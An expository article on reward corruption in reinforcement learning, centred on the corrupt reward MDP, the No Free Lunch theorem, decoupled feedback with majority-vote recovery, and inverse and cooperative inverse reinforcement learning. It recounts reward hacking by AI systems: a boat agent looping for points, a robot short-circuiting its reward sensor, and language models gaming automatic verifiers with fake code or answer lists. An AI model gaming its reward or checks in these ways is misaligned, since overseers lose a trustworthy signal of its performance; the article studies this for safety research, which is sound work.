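# Decoupled Feedback: Cross-Checking a Reward Signal That May Be Corrupt

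## When the reward an agent sees is not the true reward

Decoupled feedback lets an agent learn how good one situation is while it is in another. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal called the reward. A human supervisor may give the reward by hand, or a computer program may calculate it from sensor data or a game score. Usually the agent learns a situation's reward only by being in that situation. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) argues, using a mathematical model of reward corruption, that this leaves the agent with no defence against a reward signal that is wrong in some situations. The paper argues that several other ways of teaching an agent its goal do better because the agent can check the reward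 of one situation while in another.

### True reward and observed reward

The standard model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. A transition function gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. At every time step the agent observes its state, takes an action, moves to the next state and receives a reward.

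This model does not distinguish between the number the agent receives and what its designers want. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a case where the two differed. Researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress round the course. They had assumed that the score would reflect the informal aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon off the course where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

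Everitt and colleagues also describe an imaginary house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, making it give the maximum reading. The boat's score worked exactly as its programmers had written it, whereas the robot's sensor broke. In both cases, though, the agent receives a high reward in a state that is poor by the designers' intended standard. The same description fits an agent that hijacks its own reward channel, and one that learns from a person's behaviour but systematically misreads it.

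To cover all of these, Everitt and colleagues define a corrupt reward Markov decision process, or CRMDP. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s), a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state is by the intended standard. A corruption function C takes the state and its true reward and returns the reading that the agent gets there, the observed reward R̂(s):

R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s))

Where the sensor works correctly, C returns the true reward unchanged. In the shower, C returns 1 regardless of the true reward. In the boat race, the true reward might be the boat's final position or its finishing time, and C raises the reading on the lagoon loop, where the true reward is 0. The agent sees its states, its actions and the readings, but never Ṙ or C. Two assumptions of the model are that the agent knows which state it is in and that C does not change over time.

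Corruption in this sense differs from random noise. A noisy sensor errs in both directions, so the average of many readings approaches the true value, but the shower gives the same wrong reading on every visit. Some papers use the word more loosely. In *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026), for example, each reading has a fixed probability of being replaced by an arbitrary number. If that probability is small, most visits to any state still give a sound reading, so an agent can learn from repeated visits, which it cannot do in a corrupt state of a CRMDP.

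Errors that consistently reward wrong answers can do much more harm than random errors or errors that consistently reject correct answers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models to do sums with decimals, rewarding each answer that an automatic checker accepted, and then put faults into the checker. When its verdicts flipped at random, training slowed but reached a similar final level. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", right or wrong, the models learned to write imitation program code with an arbitrary number as its output, and their accuracy fell to almost nothing. When it rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and then went on improving.

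### Regret

To compare agents, Everitt and colleagues use regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than an optimal agent that knows the environment. Write G(μ, π) for the total true reward that a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, can expect to earn over t steps in a world μ. Then

regret of π in μ = (largest G(μ, π′) over all policies π′) − G(μ, π)

The agent knows the class of worlds it might be in, but not which of them it is in. Its worst-case regret is its highest regret in any world in that class. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does regret per time step. A boat that circles the lagoon forever and earns no true reward, when it could have earned 1 at every step, has a regret per step of 1.

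A small experiment in the 2017 report shows how far observed and true reward can diverge. An agent moves about a grid of 25 tiles. One tile has an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, a goal tile has 0.9 for both, and empty tiles give 0.1. Everitt and colleagues ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state, for a million steps and repeated the run 100 times. Q-learning seeks the highest observed reward, so the agent favored the tile with the false reading. Its observed reward averaged 0.923 and its true reward 0.0085, whereas an agent that walked to the goal tile and stayed there would have averaged a true reward close to 0.9. With four goal tiles instead of one, the average true reward was 0.0092.

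### The mirror-image argument

In general, even a cleverer learner could not tell that the bad tile's reward is false. Theorem 11 of the report, the No Free Lunch theorem, shows that if, as far as the agent knows, every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof gives every world a twin. In the twin the true reward of each state is inverted, so that a state worth 0.9 is worth 0.1, and the corruption function changes to compensate:

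Ṙ⁻(s) = 1 − Ṙ(s) and C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x)

The reading in the twin is C⁻(s, 1 − Ṙ(s)), which equals C(s, Ṙ(s)), the reading in the original. An agent therefore receives the same readings and acts the same way in both worlds. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at each step, so they add up to t over t steps.

The robot can spend each step in the shower or in the kitchen, where it bakes cakes. Both places give an observed reward of 1. In one world the shower's reward is false, so the true reward is 0 in the shower and 1 in the kitchen. In a second world the kitchen's reward is false, so the true reward is 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. A robot that spends k of 100 steps in the kitchen earns a true reward of k in the first world and 100 − k in the second. It could have earned 100 in either world, so its regret is 100 − k in the first and k in the second, and at least one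 of these must be 50 or more. Splitting the time evenly makes both exactly 50, which is the lowest worst-case regret any strategy can achieve.

In the general case, let M be the most that any policy can earn in a world and m the least. A policy that earns G there has regret M − G. In the twin, the best possible total is t − m and the policy earns t − G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the worst policy's regret in the original world, so the larger of them is at least half of that. Applying this to the world with the widest gap between M and m gives the theorem.

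Everitt and colleagues do not find the result surprising, because if any corruption function is possible, the readings have no connection with the true reward. The theorem is useful because it shows that an agent needs a further assumption or source of information before it can learn anything about the true reward from its readings.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a toy boat race in which the agent earns points for entering an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. Stepping back and forth on one tile earns as much as driving laps, and they ask how an agent could know that this is not an equally valid way to earn reward. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the race into text and trained language models on it. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters settled into the back-and-forth loop, with an observed reward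 of about 22 and a score near 0 on the hidden measure of laps. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, drove laps without any training on the task, with an observed reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the trained models' failure to poor exploration, because those models never tried a full lap. But trying one would have given them very little reason to change, since the observed reward for driving laps was only about 2 points higher. The larger model had worked out the track's purpose from the layout of the grid, and the reward does not contain that information.

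The argument has a close modern counterpart in the training of language models on verifiable rewards, where an automatic checker, the verifier, accepts or rejects each answer. Such verifiers do accept some wrong answers. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models trained this way, when asked for a general rule about which trains go east, would list the answer for each train instead and pass the check. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) considers a verifier that accepts every correct answer and possibly some incorrect ones. It proves that the complete training record looks the same whether or not all the accepted answers are correct, so no monitor working from the record can detect the errors. A correction that relies on the record alone also cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers, because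 correct answers and errors could be swapped without changing the record. An outside audit can help distinguish these possibilities by establishing whether a particular accepted answer is correct, which rules out every possibility that disagrees.

### Limiting the corruption

Designers usually know something about where a reward signal is reliable. Everitt and colleagues express this knowledge by assuming that the readings are correct in a set of safe states, which may be empty, and that at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. The safe states might be those in which the robot is back in the laboratory, where engineers have checked its sensors, and q might be a small fraction of the number of risky states.

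"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" considers and rejects a more familiar assumption, that observed and true reward never differ by more than some small amount. All of the paper's examples violate it. In the shower, the agent observes a reward of 1 when the true reward may be 0, and the boat's loop also produces a large gap.

Limited corruption excludes the mirror-image twins, since inverting every reward would usually take far more than q corrupt states. It may still mislead a careful agent, even one that does not chase the reading for its own sake. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, had proposed an agent of roughly this kind, which treats each reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function and tries to maximise the utility. They proved that, with a further restriction on its actions, the agent has no incentive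 to tamper with its own sensor. But they also assumed that readings go wrong only when the agent deliberately makes them go wrong, so their result does not cover a robot that wanders into the shower by accident.

### Reward as evidence, and the swap of two states

Theorem 16 of the 2017 report concerns the hope without that assumption. It compares two idealised agents. Each starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every world in the class, and updates it on what it observes. One agent maximises expected observed reward, while the other maximises expected true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence.

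Everitt and colleagues assume conditions that make the task easy for both agents. The agent can reach every state, can never get stuck, and can stay wherever it likes. Good states are also plentiful. For any level δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them are worth 0.5 or more. Even so, whenever q is at least 2, there are classes of worlds in which both agents have a long-run worst-case regret per step of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states. With eight risky states, this regret is 0.875. (The shorter conference version of the paper gives the formula with the number of all states in place of n.)

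The proof swaps two states. Suppose the agent has visited eight risky states and observed a different reward in each, from 1/8 up to 1.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 1/8 | 2/8 | 3/8 | 4/8 | 5/8 | 6/8 | 7/8 | 1 |
| True reward if no state is corrupt | 1/8 | 2/8 | 3/8 | 4/8 | 5/8 | 6/8 | 7/8 | 1 |
| True reward if states 1 and 8 are corrupt | 1 | 2/8 | 3/8 | 4/8 | 5/8 | 6/8 | 7/8 | 1/8 |

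The agent that maximises observed reward goes to state 8 and stays there. If the bottom row gives the true rewards, it earns 1/8 per step when it could have earned 1 in state 1, a loss of 7/8 per step. The bottom row satisfies all the assumptions because only two states are corrupt and the true rewards are the same eight numbers in a different order, so good states are as common as before. The example needs two corrupt states because lowering the true reward of state 8 alone would leave two of the eight states at 1/8, which is more poor states than the assumption of plentiful reward allows.

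An agent that treats reward as evidence can take all of this into account and still do no better. The readings are the same in both worlds, so no number of visits changes the prior odds between them. The agent eventually settles on the state that looks most promising given its prior and the readings, but there is always a world with those readings in which that state is worth 1/8. If it trusts high readings and chooses state 8, the bad world is the bottom row. If it takes a perfect score as a sign of a fault and chooses state 7, the bad world is one where states 7 and 1 are corrupt, with true rewards of 1/8 and 1. If it is suspicious enough to choose state 1, it fails even when every sensor is sound, because its true reward is then the observed 1/8.

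The proof requires a prior that ranks one state above all others once the agent has seen them all, but almost every prior does this. The regret grows with the number of risky states, n, because the lowest reward in the construction is 1/n. With two risky states the regret is 0.5, and with a hundred it is 0.99.

One objection is that this is a worst case, in a class of worlds that Everitt and colleagues designed to be difficult. An agent whose prior correctly treated the exchanged worlds as rare would lose little on average. They reply that in the motivating examples the corrupt states are the ones the agent prefers, which would be very unlikely if corruption fell on states at random. This seems right for states whose observed reward is too high, since an agent that searches for the highest observed reward will find them wherever they are. It gives less support to the other half of the exchange,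 in which an excellent state has the lowest observed reward. The theorem also covers only these two agents. An agent that picks at random among states with high observed reward, a method known as quantilisation, has a better guarantee under the same assumptions.

### Self-observing states

The exchange of states 1 and 8 goes unnoticed because, in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. Everitt and colleagues call such states "self-observing". The robot can read the shower's reward only in the shower, through the sensor that the shower has short-circuited, and it gets the same reading every time it returns. Working sensors elsewhere do not help, because a correct reading in the laboratory or the kitchen covers only that room. Even if the robot knows for certain that at most two states are corrupt, no observation helps it identify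 them or contradicts a state that overstates its own reward.

If a person in the kitchen told the robot how much standing in the shower is worth, the short circuit would not affect that information. This is decoupled feedback, and Theorem 19 of the report gives conditions under which an agent with such feedback can recover the true reward of every state.

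## Decoupled feedback and the conditions for recovering the true reward

Definition 17 of the 2017 report changes what the agent observes and leaves the rest of the model alone. An ordinary corrupt reward MDP has one observed reward function for the whole environment. Everitt and colleagues replace it with a collection, one function R̂_s for each state s that the agent can be in. At each step in state s, the agent sees a pair

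(s′, R̂_s(s′))

Here s is the agent's current state, called the observing state, and s′ is a randomly sampled state, which may be s or any other state. R̂_s(s′) is the reading of the reward of s′ that the agent gets in s. The reading is either a number or a blank, #, which means the agent cannot read the reward of s′ from s. A robot in the kitchen might see (kitchen, 1) at one step, (shower, 0) at the next and (cellar, #) at the one after. A reading is wrong when it is a number other than the true reward Ṙ(s′), so the definition needs no separate corruption function.

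The pair does not affect what the agent earns. A robot in the kitchen earns the kitchen's true reward at that step, even if the reading is about the shower. Research on "monitored" Markov decision processes also separates earning a reward from seeing it. In *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent sometimes receives a symbol for "unobservable reward" instead of a number. In one example, it can press a button that makes rewards visible but carries a penalty while switched on. The agent has to press the button to find out where the reward is, but the best policy is to walk there with the button off, because the agent earns the reward even without seeing it. In this research, the readings are about what the agent is doing at the time. Definition 17 adds readings about other states, which *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes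 as feedback on hypotheticals.

### Observation graphs

An observation graph has a dot for each state and an arrow from s to s′ whenever the agent can read the reward of s′ while in s. For ordinary reinforcement learning with five states, the graph is five separate dots, each with one arrow looping back to itself, because R̂_s(s′) in Definition 17 is blank whenever s and s′ differ. With decoupled feedback, arrows also run between dots, and several may point to the same one. The arrows don't represent the agent's movements, so there can be an arrow from the kitchen to the shower even if the robot has to cross the hall to get there.

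A state's observer set contains every state with an arrow pointing to that state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state's observer set contains only the state itself. With decoupled feedback, it may contain many states or none.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a choice with an outcome of the last kind. Going right leads to a snake, going up leads to gold bars, and going left leads either to a snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent can never see the result of going left, however often it tries. The paper's agent assumes the worst about anything it cannot observe, so it takes the gold even when the chest is there. This limits the worst-case damage but does not recover the missing reward.

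### Rooms, sensors and informants

Whether feedback is decoupled depends on where the agent is when it receives a reading, not on how many sensors it has. Suppose engineers fit the robot with five reward sensors and it reads all five in the shower. All five readings are about the shower, and the shower is also the observing state, so its dot still has a single loop and the feedback is not decoupled. Water that short-circuits one sensor may well short-circuit all five. The extra sensors have some use, since a mismatch would show that at least one is faulty. But to recover the true reward from them, the robot would need a limit on how many sensors can fail together, and the 2017 model only limits how many states are corrupt.

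Asking a person in the kitchen about the shower, by contrast, adds an arrow from the kitchen to the shower, so this feedback is decoupled. Asking five people in the kitchen adds no more arrows than asking one, but asking the same person in each of the kitchen, the hall and the laboratory adds three. If the robot is in the kitchen and remembers a reading it took in the shower, that is not a new reading, and its observing state is still the shower.

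A harder case is a sensor fixed to the shower wall that broadcasts its reading through the house. The robot can receive the reading in the kitchen, so this is decoupled feedback under Definition 17. But if water has damaged the sensor, the robot receives the same false reading in every room. Decoupled feedback can therefore be as misleading as an ordinary reward signal. Whether it helps depends on where the errors come from.

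### Errors that depend on where the agent is

Everitt and colleagues deal with this by adapting their assumption of limited corruption. Assumption 12′ has two parts:

- In every safe state s, R̂_s(s′) is either the true reward Ṙ(s′) or blank, for every s′.
- The same holds in all but at most q of the remaining states.

Under decoupled feedback, a state is corrupt if any reading made in it is wrong, even if its other readings are correct. The difference between such a state and a state about which readings are wrong is crucial here. It disappears when states are self-observing, because each state then gives readings only about itself.

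The assumption suits errors that depend on the state where the robot takes the reading, not on the state the reading is about. Everitt and colleagues call this sensory corruption. For example, a short circuit in the shower can spoil any reading the robot takes there, including readings about the kitchen, but not readings it takes elsewhere. In such cases, engineers can plausibly make some states safe, and most other states plausibly have no wrong readings at all.

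Suppose the true rewards are 1 for the kitchen, 0 for the shower and 0.5 for the hall, and the robot can read all three rewards from each room. The table compares a short circuit that raises every reading taken in the shower with an informant who thinks standing in the shower is excellent. Each cell lists the readings for the kitchen, the shower and the hall, in that order.

| Where the robot is | Short circuit in the shower | Informant who overrates the shower |
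|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1, 0, 0.5 | 1, 1, 0.5 |
| Shower | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0.5 |
| Hall | 1, 0, 0.5 | 1, 1, 0.5 |
| Number of corrupt states | 1 | 3 |

The short circuit corrupts one row, so the robot reads 0, 1 and 0 for the shower, and the majority is right. The informant's error corrupts the shower's entry in every row, so all three readings are wrongly 1. Both columns are possible under Definition 17, but Assumption 12′ with q = 1 allows only the short circuit. Everitt and colleagues accept that errors such as a supervisor's misjudgements probably need other assumptions.

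Even with decoupled feedback, the agent can recover the true reward only if corruption is limited. Otherwise the mirror-image argument still applies, because the agent cannot distinguish a world with no corrupt states from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way.

### Two states and at most one corrupt

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the assumption with a world of two states in which every reward is 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one state is corrupt, so q = 1. The true rewards of the two states could be (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) or (1, 1).

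Suppose an agent with decoupled feedback can read the rewards of two states from either state, and from each it reads 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2. An ordinary learner reads each state's reward only while in that state, so it gets a single 0 for state 1 and a single 1 for state 2. For each possible pair of true rewards, one can count how many states would have to be corrupt to produce these readings.

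| True rewards | Corrupt states needed, decoupled feedback | Corrupt states needed, ordinary feedback |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |

Since at most one state is corrupt, the agent with decoupled feedback can rule out every pair of true rewards except (0, 1). Any other pair would mean that the readings in both states were wrong. The ordinary learner can rule out only (1, 0). Corruption in state 2 would explain its readings if the true rewards were (0, 0), and corruption in state 1 would explain them if the true rewards were (1, 1). The learner therefore cannot determine the true reward of either state.

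### Theorem 19 and the majority vote

Theorem 19 covers any number of states. It assumes that the class of possible worlds is countable and communicating, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time, with one upper limit for the whole class. It also assumes limited corruption in the sense of Assumption 12′. The agent can then learn the true reward of every state in a finite expected number of steps if each state s′ meets at least one of two conditions:

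- the agent can read the reward of s′ from a safe state, or
- the agent can read the reward of s′ from more than 2q states.

Different states may meet different conditions. For example, the robot might learn the shower's reward from an engineer in the laboratory and the cellar's reward by comparing readings from many rooms.

If the agent has a reading from a safe state, it can accept that reading. Otherwise it takes a majority vote. Suppose n observing states each provide a reading of the reward of s′, where n is more than 2q. At most q of these states are corrupt, so at least n − q of the readings equal the true reward Ṙ(s′). Since n − q is more than q, the true reward wins the vote even if every corrupt state gives the same false reading. With q = 2 and five observing states, the worst split is three correct readings against two wrong ones.

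The limit q applies to the whole environment, whereas n is the size of one state's observer set. If at most 20 rooms in a 1,000-room house are corrupt, the robot needs to be able to read each room's reward from at least 41 rooms, which can be anywhere in the house. Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot meet this condition unless q is 0, because each observer set has only one member. If q is greater than 0, the theorem applies only if every state is safe. Everitt and colleagues think that learning from stories and semi-supervised reinforcement learning can realistically meet the conditions, and that inverse reinforcement learning often cannot.

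The vote depends on q being right. Suppose the designers assume that at most two states are corrupt, but three of the five observing states give the same false number. The vote then returns that number, and the three-to-two split looks the same as it would if the majority were correct. The theorem does not provide a way for the agent to learn q from the readings.

### How long it takes

To show that the agent can collect every reading it needs, Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that chooses its actions at random. Let |S| be the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Let D be the diameter, which is the expected number of steps that the best route takes between the two states that are hardest to get between, in the worst world of the class. The bound on the expected time is

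4 · D · |A|^(2D) · |S|³

The derivation is easiest to follow with numbers, so take D = 3, two actions and five states.

1. For any target state, some policy reaches it in at most 3 steps on average. A non-negative quantity exceeds twice its average at most half the time (Markov's inequality), so this policy arrives within 6 steps with a probability of at least 1/2.
2. An agent acting at random makes the same six choices as that policy with a probability of 1/2⁶, or 1/64. In any stretch of six steps it therefore reaches the target with a probability of at least 1/128.
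3. It needs at most 128 such stretches on average, which is 768 steps.
4. At each visit, the chance that the reading is about the particular state s′ that the agent still needs is 1/5. Getting that reading takes 3,840 steps on average.
5. There are 25 pairs of an observing state and a state to read about, which gives 96,000 steps.

The agent can detect when it has finished by recording each pair it sees, including those that turn out to be blank.

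The bound is meant to show that the time is finite, and it is very loose. It adds up the waiting times for the 25 pairs as if the agent collected them one after another, although a single walk collects many at once. It also assumes that the agent never learns how to get from one state to another. An agent with a map could return to any state in at most four steps on average, one to leave and three to come back. Even collecting the pairs one at a time, it would need no more than 500 steps, compared with the bound of 96,000. Most of the difference comes from the factor |A|^(2D), which grows exponentially with the distance D. Increasing D from 3 to 10 raises the bound to about 5.2 billion steps.

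### Regret after the reward is known

Theorem 20 turns this into a result about regret. It concerns the agent that maximises expected true reward and treats each reading as evidence, which can have a long-run regret per step close to 1 with ordinary feedback. Under the conditions of Theorem 19, its regret per step tends to 0. The agent's way of reasoning is the same in both cases, and the improvement comes entirely from the feedback. (The conference version of the paper, in which Everitt and colleagues leave out the separate result on learning the reward, numbers this one Theorem 19.)

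The proof first builds a simpler policy that does well. This policy explores at random until it has learned the true reward function and then switches to UCRL2, a standard algorithm for learning to act well in a Markov decision process without corruption. If N is the bound on the exploration time, the policy's regret after t steps is at most

N + c · D · |S| · √(t · |A| · log t) + √t

where c is about 41.6. The first term covers exploration, since the agent can lose at most 1 per step. The middle term is the regret of UCRL2 when it works as intended. The last covers its small chance of failing, which the proof sets at 1/√t and which could cost the agent all t steps. Every term grows more slowly than t, so the regret per step tends to 0.

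In the example with five states, the bound is about 0.38 per step after 100 million steps and about 0.04 after 10 billion. Nearly all of this comes from UCRL2 rather than the 96,000 steps of exploration, because UCRL2 would have to learn where each action leads even if every reading were correct.

The second half of the proof compares this policy with the agent that treats readings as evidence. If the agent's regret kept growing in proportion to t in some possible world, its average regret, weighted by the prior, would also grow in proportion to t, because the agent gives every possible world a positive prior probability. Its average regret would then eventually exceed that of the simpler policy, which is impossible because the agent by definition chooses the policy with the lowest average regret. The argument applies to an idealised agent that can compare all policies, and it does not show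 how fast that agent's regret falls in a particular world.

### Detecting an error and correcting it

The example with two states does not meet the conditions of Theorem 19. Neither state is safe, and the agent can read each reward from only two states, which is 2q, while the theorem requires more than 2q. The agent still recovers both rewards because the readings happen to agree.

When at most q states are corrupt, a number can be a state's true reward only if at most q observing states give a different reading, because all of those states would have to be corrupt. This rule implies three thresholds.

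**Any disagreement reveals corruption.** If two readings of the same state's reward differ, at least one of the observing states is corrupt. The agent can detect this from only two readings, without knowing q.

Assuming at most q states are corrupt, if more than q states observe a reward and all give the same value, that value is correct. If q or fewer states observe it, they could all be corrupt, so the value could be wrong even if they all give the same one.

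**More than 2q observing states guarantee a correct majority**, however the readings turn out.

The table applies the rule with q = 2.

| Observing states | Readings | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 1 | any |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 or 0 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 or 0 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

With three or four observing states, the agent can recover the true reward from some sets of readings but not from others. A three-to-one majority is conclusive, but a two-to-one majority is not, because both states in the majority may be corrupt. To guarantee recovery before seeing any readings, designers need at least five observing states. This rule uses only the readings of a single state's reward. Readings of other states' rewards may show that an observing state is corrupt, and Everitt and colleagues note that an agent that excludes such states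 can recover the true reward under slightly weaker conditions.

The two-state example turns out differently if the readings disagree. Let the states be the kitchen and the shower, again with q = 1. In the kitchen, the robot reads 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the shower. In the shower, it reads 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower. Exactly one of the two states must be corrupt, but the robot cannot tell which. If it is the shower, the true rewards are 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the shower, and if it is the kitchen, they are reversed. An ordinary learner faces the same two possible worlds when both rooms give a reading of 1, so the lowest worst-case regret the robot can achieve is again 50 out of 100 steps.

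Some faults cause no regret even when the robot cannot locate them. Suppose the short circuit raises both readings taken in the shower to 1, while the readings taken in the kitchen are still 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the shower. The robot cannot tell which room is corrupt or what the shower's true reward is. But both rooms give 1 for the kitchen, and since at most one room is corrupt, that reading must be correct. The robot can stay in the kitchen and have no regret in either world.

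Control engineers found the same thresholds when they studied attacks on the sensors of physical systems. Lee, Shim and Eun (2018), in *On Redundant Observability*, call a set of sensors "q-error detectable" if no corruption of q or fewer sensors can turn the readings of one physical condition into exactly those of another. They prove that this is true exactly when the condition can still be worked out after discarding any q of the sensors. If each room gives one number for the shower's reward, at least one number must be left after discarding q of them, so there must be more than q rooms.

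*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) gives both thresholds. Suppose a system has p sensors, and let θ be the largest number such that any p − θ of them are enough to work out the system's state. Without noise, an observer can detect up to θ corrupted sensors, and can correct for k of them exactly when k is less than (θ + 1)/2. The reasoning comes from error-correcting codes. Any two different states produce readings that differ in at least θ + 1 sensors. An attacker who controls at most θ sensors cannot turn one set of readings into the other, but an attacker who controls half of the differing sensors can produce a set halfway between them. If n rooms each give the shower's reward, any one correct reading is enough, so θ is n − 1. The robot can then detect up to n − 1 corrupt rooms, and can correct for q of them if q is less than n/2, the same condition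 as in Theorem 19.

One example in that paper has five sensors, two of which an attacker controls. A majority vote fails even though five is more than twice two, because one sensor gives the same output for both of the conditions being considered. Of the other four, two match one condition and two match the other, so there is no way to choose between them. The corresponding case for the robot is a room where the reading about the shower is blank. The robot may have five rooms to consult, but only those that give a number count towards the 2q + 1 it needs.

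### What else the theorems assume

The vote works because readings are exact, so all correct readings of a reward are the same number. With a little noise, two uncorrupted rooms might give 0.70 and 0.72 for the hall. Disagreement would then no longer prove corruption, and there might be no majority value. If the noise is random, the agent can average many readings from each room before it compares the rooms. Everitt and colleagues suggest much the same remedy for a different agent, which revisits each state until it has a precise estimate of that state's expected reward.

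If the noise has a known maximum, the agent can set a tolerance. Lee and colleagues derive one for sensors in general. For example, if four sensors measure the same quantity, each with noise of at most 0.05, their result implies that at least one sensor must be faulty if any reading is more than 0.1 from the average. If every reading is within 0.1 of the average, the average is within 0.15 of the true value, even if three sensors are faulty, so any undetected error is too small to matter much.

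**The agent must always know which state it is in.** Suppose a fault in the shower corrupts the robot's location signal as well as its reward readings, so that the robot believes it is in the laboratory. It will then treat a false reading as coming from a safe state and accept it without a vote. If the fault makes the shower look like a different room on each of three visits, the shower can supply three false votes, although q counts it as only one corrupt state. The agent must also know which state each reading is about. Definition 17 guarantees this by including s′ in the pair, but a person in the kitchen might misunderstand the question and describe the bath instead of the shower. Everitt and colleagues list hidden and corrupted state signals among their open questions.

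**Fixed corruption.** The theorem assumes that the same states are corrupt throughout, so one reading of each pair is enough. Suppose instead that the fault moves among three rooms, corrupting at most one at a time. If the robot visits the kitchen while the kitchen is corrupt and the hall while the hall is corrupt, it will have two wrong readings and one correct one. To apply the theorem, the designers would have to set q to the number of states that are corrupt at some point during the exploration.

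In other models, corruption can vary from one reading to the next. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), each reading comes from the true reward distribution with a fixed probability, so repeated visits to a state are informative. *REALab* (2020) extends the corrupt reward MDP to feedback stored in physical registers in the agent's environment. Events in the environment can change a stored value, so an evaluation that was correct when the user gave it may be wrong by the time the agent reads it.

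The guarantee requires **finitely many states, each reachable from every other**. The agent has to visit the observing states, so a safe laboratory is useless if the robot cannot get back to it. With infinitely many states, the agent could never check every pair of observing and observed states, so it would have to infer some rewards from others. Everitt and colleagues leave open what observation graph this would require. Very large finite worlds are already difficult. With 1,000 states, two actions and D = 10, the bound on exploration time is about 4 × 10¹⁶ steps. This bound is far too generous, but even an efficient explorer would have a million pairs to check. The reachability assumption also excludes permanent damage, because the random walk in the proof enters every state, good or bad, and the robot can always leave again.

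## Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring value from human actions

An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm is given good actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses reward readings to find good actions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms for doing this in a Markov decision process. Two need the demonstrator's complete policy, and the third works from a limited set of recorded paths.

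Even if the demonstrator acts perfectly, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. In an extreme case described in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, every state has a reward of zero, so every policy is optimal and the reward function explains anything a person does. Ng and Russell's algorithms therefore use rules of thumb to choose among the candidates, preferring reward functions that make the demonstrator's actions clearly better than the alternatives and that give a non-zero reward to only a few states.

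### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the robot only watches the human act. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this rules out most teaching. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches it poorly, because a learner also needs to know where the spare supplies are and what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

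Their alternative, CIRL, is a two-player game in which a human and a robot act in the same environment, and each sees the current state and the other's actions. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a prior over possible reward functions and updates it based on what the human does. Recent papers usually call CIRL games "assistance games", as *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* notes.

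Because the two players share a reward, the human benefits from teaching the robot. In one example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that staples are much better and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1 in total, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 on the items the robot makes.

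The same leverage magnifies the loss from a misread action. If θ is 0.2 and the human makes two staples, but the robot mistakes them for two paperclips, it will make 90 paperclips, worth 18 in total, instead of 90 staples, worth 72.

### What one action reveals

A person who plans ahead judges an action by the reward of the current state plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

R(s) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

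Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, V(s′) is the total reward the person can expect from s′ onwards, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, goes through the next step. R(s) is the same for every action, so it cancels when the person compares them. Choosing a over b shows only that

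Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, b) · V(s′)

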